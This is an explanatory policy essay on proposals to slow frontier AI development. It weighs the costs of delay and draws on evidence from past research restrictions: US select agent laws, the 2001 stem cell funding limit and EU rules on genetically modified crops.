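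Amodei prefers limits on what models can do. A regulator would stop a company from training or releasing a model that passed a threshold of ability unless the model's safety had improved to match. This avoids the problems of counting compute. According to Diario TI, however, he proposes no thresholds, and his own company gave up a pledge partly because it could not tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. A government agency would face the same uncertainty. Lawmakers would have to decide whether inconclusive tests favor the company, which could then usually carry on, or the regulator, which could then block almost any advanced model.

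The proposed evaluators could see things that counting chips would not reveal, such as how a company trains its models and what it uses them for internally. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. But thezvi reports that evaluators at the leading companies do not have an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A law could require that access, but it would help only at companies the government already knows about and, for a global limit, only in countries that let foreign evaluators in.

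### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has personal as well as commercial reasons to dislike delay. Thierer argues that delay also brings higher prices, lost jobs and slower growth, and that companies learn to make a technology safer partly by using it. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a sudden halt could financially hurt people who have never used AI.

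About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year slowdown would save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay, provided it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. AI would not prevent nearly that many deaths so soon, so a smaller reduction would be enough. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could still reasonably reject the slowdown, because it could lower the chance by at most 0.1 points. A person who thinks the chance is 10% would probably accept it if the extra year went into useful safety research.

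The proposals also differ greatly in the benefits they would give up. Under Amodei's plan, doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and companies would keep training new ones at a slower pace. A ban on superintelligence would leave less powerful AI alone, but it might permanently rule out whatever benefits only superintelligence could bring. A broad restriction on AI research could do more harm than either if it stopped work on small medical models or on safety. The harm would depend on how well officials could separate dangerous research from the rest, as it does in biology.

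### Who would control the pace

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. If all companies slow down together, they tend to keep their current positions, which benefits whichever is ahead. That is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write the rules, even if Amodei's warning is true.

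Competition law might also prevent the companies from acting together. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Courts would struggle to tell an agreement made for safety from one made for profit, since both would limit what customers can buy.

Amodei accepts that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants compulsory rules, federal law that lets states go further, and companies that remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Compulsory rules would move power from the companies to officials, and a global limit could require officials to hold a great deal of it. Thierer warns that mass surveillance and conflict between countries could be worse than the risks they were meant to prevent.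 He cites one writer's suggestion that governments consider air strikes on data centres to stop dangerous AI. Waiting periods and evaluators at a few companies don't require such measures, but a worldwide limit on research might, especially if ordinary computers became powerful enough for dangerous work.

Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, although open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders slowed down by a year and the exempt companies didn't, some of the exempt companies could catch up within that year. The law would have to cover them before they overtook the leaders, and keep adding developers for as long as the slowdown lasted.

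## What broad rules have cost research

No government has yet made AI companies slow down, so nobody can measure how much that would set back research. But researchers have studied the effects of some older restrictions, including American controls on dangerous pathogens, an American limit on funding for stem cell research, and European rules on genetically modified crops. President George W. Bush imposed the stem cell limit for moral reasons, and the crop rules mainly concern food and the environment, so neither was an attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Both still show how scientists and companies react when a government makes one kind of work harder.

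### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

Of the three cases, the select agent laws of 2001 and 2002, which control who may keep certain pathogens, are the most like a field-wide safety rule because they bind everyone in the United States. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for the laws' effects in the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola by counting papers, authors and collaborations before and after 2002. For comparison, it used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent.

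After 2002, scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola each year, and many newcomers joined the field, while the government spent much more on these pathogens. But scientists published fewer papers per million dollars than before. The first two columns of the table come from *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015), and the other two are calculated from them.

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to Klebsiella |
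|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Klebsiella | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

Dias and colleagues estimated that the cost of select agent research rose two- to fivefold, which is close to the increases before adjusting for Klebsiella. If the cost of studying all three pathogens would have risen equally without the laws, the laws explain a smaller increase, especially for Ebola.

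Even the adjusted figures may overstate the laws' effect. The researchers could not match particular grants to particular papers, as CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) reports. A sudden increase in funding also tends to lower the number of papers per dollar for a while, because new laboratories must hire and train people before they can publish. Morse adds that the study did not consider the kind of research funded, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments under high containment. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the select agent programme, and he co-chaired the committee that designed its first version, so he has a reason to look for other explanations. The ones he gives are still plausible.

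Interviews illustrate how the rules could make research slower and more expensive. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, reports that some scientists said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Some had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said new staff needed six to nine months to get into a high-containment laboratory, compared with about one month when she arrived in 1998. But the Army adds its own requirements to the federal ones, so her experience may not be typical.

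Survey results are more mixed. About 40% of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds for required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. But according to Morse, 93% of investigators in a later survey thought the government should regulate these agents. Many scientists apparently disliked the paperwork but didn't want to abolish the rules.

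The evidence on foreign collaboration is inconsistent. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited it for both Ebola and anthrax. In the published results, however, joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola. They became less common for anthrax, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The laws should have affected that research least, so something else probably contributed to the decline.

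### The stem cell funding limit of 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. American scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using a process that destroys the embryo. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories can keep growing and share. In August 2001, President Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on new ones. The policy did not ban the research, because scientists could still use private or state money to work on any line.

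It was also the first time scientists could get federal grants for this research. The previous administration had invited applications but had not awarded any money, so the restriction was a loss only compared with what scientists had expected.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important papers from before the policy. They compared citations by authors in the United States with citations by authors elsewhere. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. If American stem cell research fell behind the rest of the world while American research on RNA interference did not, the policy was a likely cause. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affect both fields, such as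 the growth of science in Asia.

American research that built on the 16 papers was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The gap averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and the researchers could no longer detect it in 2007. They estimated the overall shortfall at 35–40%.

Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions recovered only partly, probably because rich universities could find other money. By 2006, the Harvard Stem Cell Institute had received about $50 million from donors. Harvard had to keep this work physically separate from anything with federal funding, so several of its scientists ran a second laboratory. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, which suggests that some scientists got around the limit by working with people in more permissive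 countries.

The decline in 2001 is hard to explain because Bush didn't announce the policy until August, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, though they admit they can't fully separate its effect from the policy's. Scientists would still have had to change their plans very quickly for that uncertainty to affect papers published in 2001.

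The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem cell research instead of RNA interference, they found a significant American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to adult or animal cells, so the policy affected both groups. If that is right, some of the lost research was replaced by similar work that the government would fund.

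Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. In a large database, they found 1,847 papers about human embryonic stem cells published by 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem cell research.

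The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that American research lagged at first and later caught up. Vakili and colleagues looked at papers from the whole decade, most of which were published after the recovery. They found only 42 from the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so even a large percentage fall in those years would hardly change the total. The 16 papers that Furman and colleagues followed together received about 500 citations a year, so many of the citing papers probably drew on stem cell discoveries without using human embryonic cells.

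Vakili and colleagues found that stem cell research moved toward states that funded it and countries with flexible policies. Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began funding it in 2005 or 2006. Their output rose sharply, while output fell in states that never funded it. Scientists in California alone contributed to 30% of American stem cell papers. Abroad, countries with flexible policies had 54% of stem cell papers, compared with 37% of papers on RNA interference.

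Research on human embryonic stem cells suffered much more in countries with stricter policies, some of which banned parts of it by law. Ten such countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, produced 25% of papers on RNA interference but only 11% of human embryonic stem cell papers. A rule that binds everyone in a country may therefore reduce research far more than a funding condition does. But this comparison is weaker evidence than a change over time, because the moral objections that led to the laws might have discouraged scientists even without them.

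### Crops, by technique or by product

The European Union regulates genetically modified crops mainly by the technique used to make them. Developers who use a covered technique need a risk assessment and authorisation before selling the crop, and food made from it must carry a label. US regulators look mainly at the finished plant and its likely effects, so they may scrutinise a new trait whatever technique produced it.

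The American system also considers how a product was made. For decades, the Department of Agriculture decided whether to review a modified plant largely based on whether the developer had used genetic material from a plant pest. In 2011 it concluded that a lawn grass engineered to survive a weedkiller needed no review because the developer had avoided such material. The department's 2020 rule exempted many gene-edited plants, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024.

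Rules about technique can treat similar products differently. In 1996 the German company BASF applied to grow a potato it had genetically modified to produce a purer starch for industry, and the European Commission did not approve it until 2010. Meanwhile, another group in Germany used chemicals to cause random mutations in potatoes and selected one with much the same starch. This potato needed no approval as a genetically modified crop, because the EU's 2001 directive exempts older methods of mutagenesis.

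It was unclear whether the exemption also covered newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a chosen point in a plant's DNA. A French farmers' union and several other groups went to court, and in July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover them. The court held that all mutagenesis produces genetically modified organisms, but that only methods with a long safety record are exempt. It reasoned that the newer methods might carry risks similar to inserting foreign genes and could produce new varieties much faster.

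Many plant scientists objected that random mutagenesis can change thousands of places in a plant's DNA, while an edit might change only one. Inspectors may also be unable to tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation, which makes the rule hard to enforce on imports. But breeders know from the start whether a rule about technique applies to them, whereas a rule about products requires someone to decide in advance which traits are dangerous.

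Nobody has measured the effect of the European rules on research as carefully as Furman and colleagues measured that of the stem cell limit. In 2011, the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six large crop companies for an industry association. The companies put the average cost of bringing a new genetically modified trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory tests and approvals. They had an interest in reporting high costs. The survey also can't show how much Europe added, because the total covers approvals in several parts of the world and there was no comparison group.

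Estimates of delay need similar care. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2017) calculated that the EU took an average of 1,763 days, almost five years, to approve a genetically modified crop. The American average after 1998 was longer, at 2,467 days, but it includes years of field trials that the European figure mostly leaves out. Most European approvals are for imports, and European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, a maize that the EU approved in 1998.

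In a survey by Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, many companies said they had stopped or reduced their work on gene editing after the 2018 ruling. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to North Carolina in 2012. It blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians, so looser rules might not have kept it in Germany. *Maintaining Innovation and Security in Biotechnology* (Johnson and Prosnitz, 2017) describes a similar case in nuclear power. American companies stopped ordering reactors because the economics had changed, before the Three Mile Island accident led to the rules that many people blame.

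The EU is moving partly towards regulation by product. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed a law on new genomic techniques, which include gene editing. It divides the resulting plants into two groups:

- Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding escape most of the rules on genetically modified crops. Their seeds still need a label, and organic farmers may not use them.
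- Plants with more complex changes stay under the existing rules, as do all plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticides.

The exclusion of herbicide tolerance and insecticides is based on traits, which do not determine what the 2001 directive covers. The new rules will not apply until two years after the law enters into force, so in December 2026 the directive and the 2018 ruling still govern edited crops in Europe.

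### Which costs the studies measured

A restriction can cost researchers money, stop useful work, move it abroad, or favor large institutions over small ones. The table shows how far the evidence covers each effect.

| Kind of cost | Select agents | Stem cells | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and security | Surveys and interviews; included in the cost per paper | Not measured | Estimated by large companies |
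| Abandoned projects | Higher turnover of authors, plus individual reports | Estimated from missing follow-on papers | Reported by companies |
| Lost defensive research | Not measured | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Displacement abroad | Only changes in joint papers | Measured by country | Individual examples |
| Advantage for large institutions | Looked for and not found | Found for elite universities | Likely, but not measured |

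Paperwork is the easiest burden to reduce without weakening a rule. Casman thought the government could start by removing the most absurd record-keeping. It could also concentrate security on the most dangerous pathogens, as it did in 2012 when it placed some agents in a top tier.

Abandoned projects are harder to count because they leave few records. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select agent research after the laws passed, and some curators reportedly destroyed their microbe collections instead of registering them. But CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of scientists. Morse points out that collections also disappear when nobody pays to maintain them, and that the select agent programme tried to place unwanted ones elsewhere. The higher turnover of authors may be partly due to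 graduate students changing fields after finishing their degrees.

The most serious harm from a rule about pathogens could be the loss of defensive research, because the experiments it restricts can also help scientists develop vaccines and treatments. Participants in the workshop that Johnson and Prosnitz summarise worried that treaties might prevent scientists from studying certain threats and so delay defences against them. Hensley's experience makes this plausible. She spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan, and still did not have it when she spoke to Grant. Counting papers does not reveal such a loss, because scientists could publish more every year and still be late with a treatment needed in an outbreak.

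Vakili and colleagues describe the movement of stem cell research abroad as "scientific resilience". This was good for medicine, because patients everywhere could benefit from a discovery in Singapore. But if a safety rule had displaced research likely to start a pandemic, much of the danger would have remained. Evidence that a restriction barely reduced research worldwide may therefore also be evidence that it did little to make the world safer.

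Whether a broad rule favours large institutions seems to depend on what it requires. Under the select agent laws, research spread to more institutions, probably because there was so much new money, although many people had expected it to become concentrated in a few well-equipped laboratories that controlled access to the pathogens. The stem cell limit favoured rich universities. Crop approvals probably favour large companies, because a firm with one promising plant has to pay for much the same tests on it as a firm with fifty plants in development.

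### Disasters that do not happen

These studies measure how much rules slow research, which shows up as fewer papers or more spending on each one. They don't account for any catastrophes the rules prevented, because events that never happened can't be counted.

In 1995 an Ohio man with links to a white supremacist group used false letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered plague bacteria by phone. No law stopped him from acquiring them, but the supplier became suspicious and alerted the authorities. Police recovered the vials unopened. Under the select agent programme, which now regulates such microbes, laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 transfers, according to Morse. The rules may have stopped people like the Ohio man, or perhaps nobody tried. They would do little about someone who can isolate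 anthrax from nature, or about a trusted insider. Investigators traced the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters to a federal laboratory.

Although nobody can observe the benefit directly, analysts can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. In an invented example, a rule costs $2 billion a year in lost research, paperwork and enforcement, and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.02 percentage points, for example from 0.10% to 0.08%, because 0.02% of $10 trillion is $2 billion.

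| Assumed cut in the yearly chance | Average saving per year | Result after the $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | $20 billion | Gain of $18 billion |
| 0.02 percentage points | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| 0.002 percentage points | $200 million | Loss of $1.8 billion |

If the true reduction in risk is a tenth of what the rule's supporters assume, the rule wastes 90% of what it costs. To break even, it would have to cost at most $200 million a year, or the disaster would have to be ten times as bad as assumed.

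Even a century without the disaster would provide almost no evidence about which row of the table was right or whether the rule had worked. A country has about a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster for that long if the yearly risk is 0.10%, and about a 92% chance if it is 0.08%.

Better studies of cost would be of limited help. If the rule turned out to cost $4 billion a year, it would need to cut the chance of disaster by 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.02 to be worthwhile. Experts' estimates of the chance of a pandemic or an AI disaster often differ by much more than a factor of two. Evidence about how a disaster might happen, such as near misses and tests of dangerous capabilities, is probably more useful than another count of papers.

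Looking only at a rule's total costs and benefits can also miss a part that is wasteful. Suppose the $2 billion rule covers a whole field, but officials could cover only the most dangerous tenth of the work for $200 million a year and still achieve three-quarters of the reduction. The narrower rule would save $1.5 billion a year on average, for a net gain of $1.3 billion. Extending it to the rest of the field would cost another $1.8 billion a year and save only $500 million. If the reductions were ten times smaller, the narrower rule would save $150 million a year, for a net loss of $50 million, while the broad rule would have a net loss of $1.8 billion.
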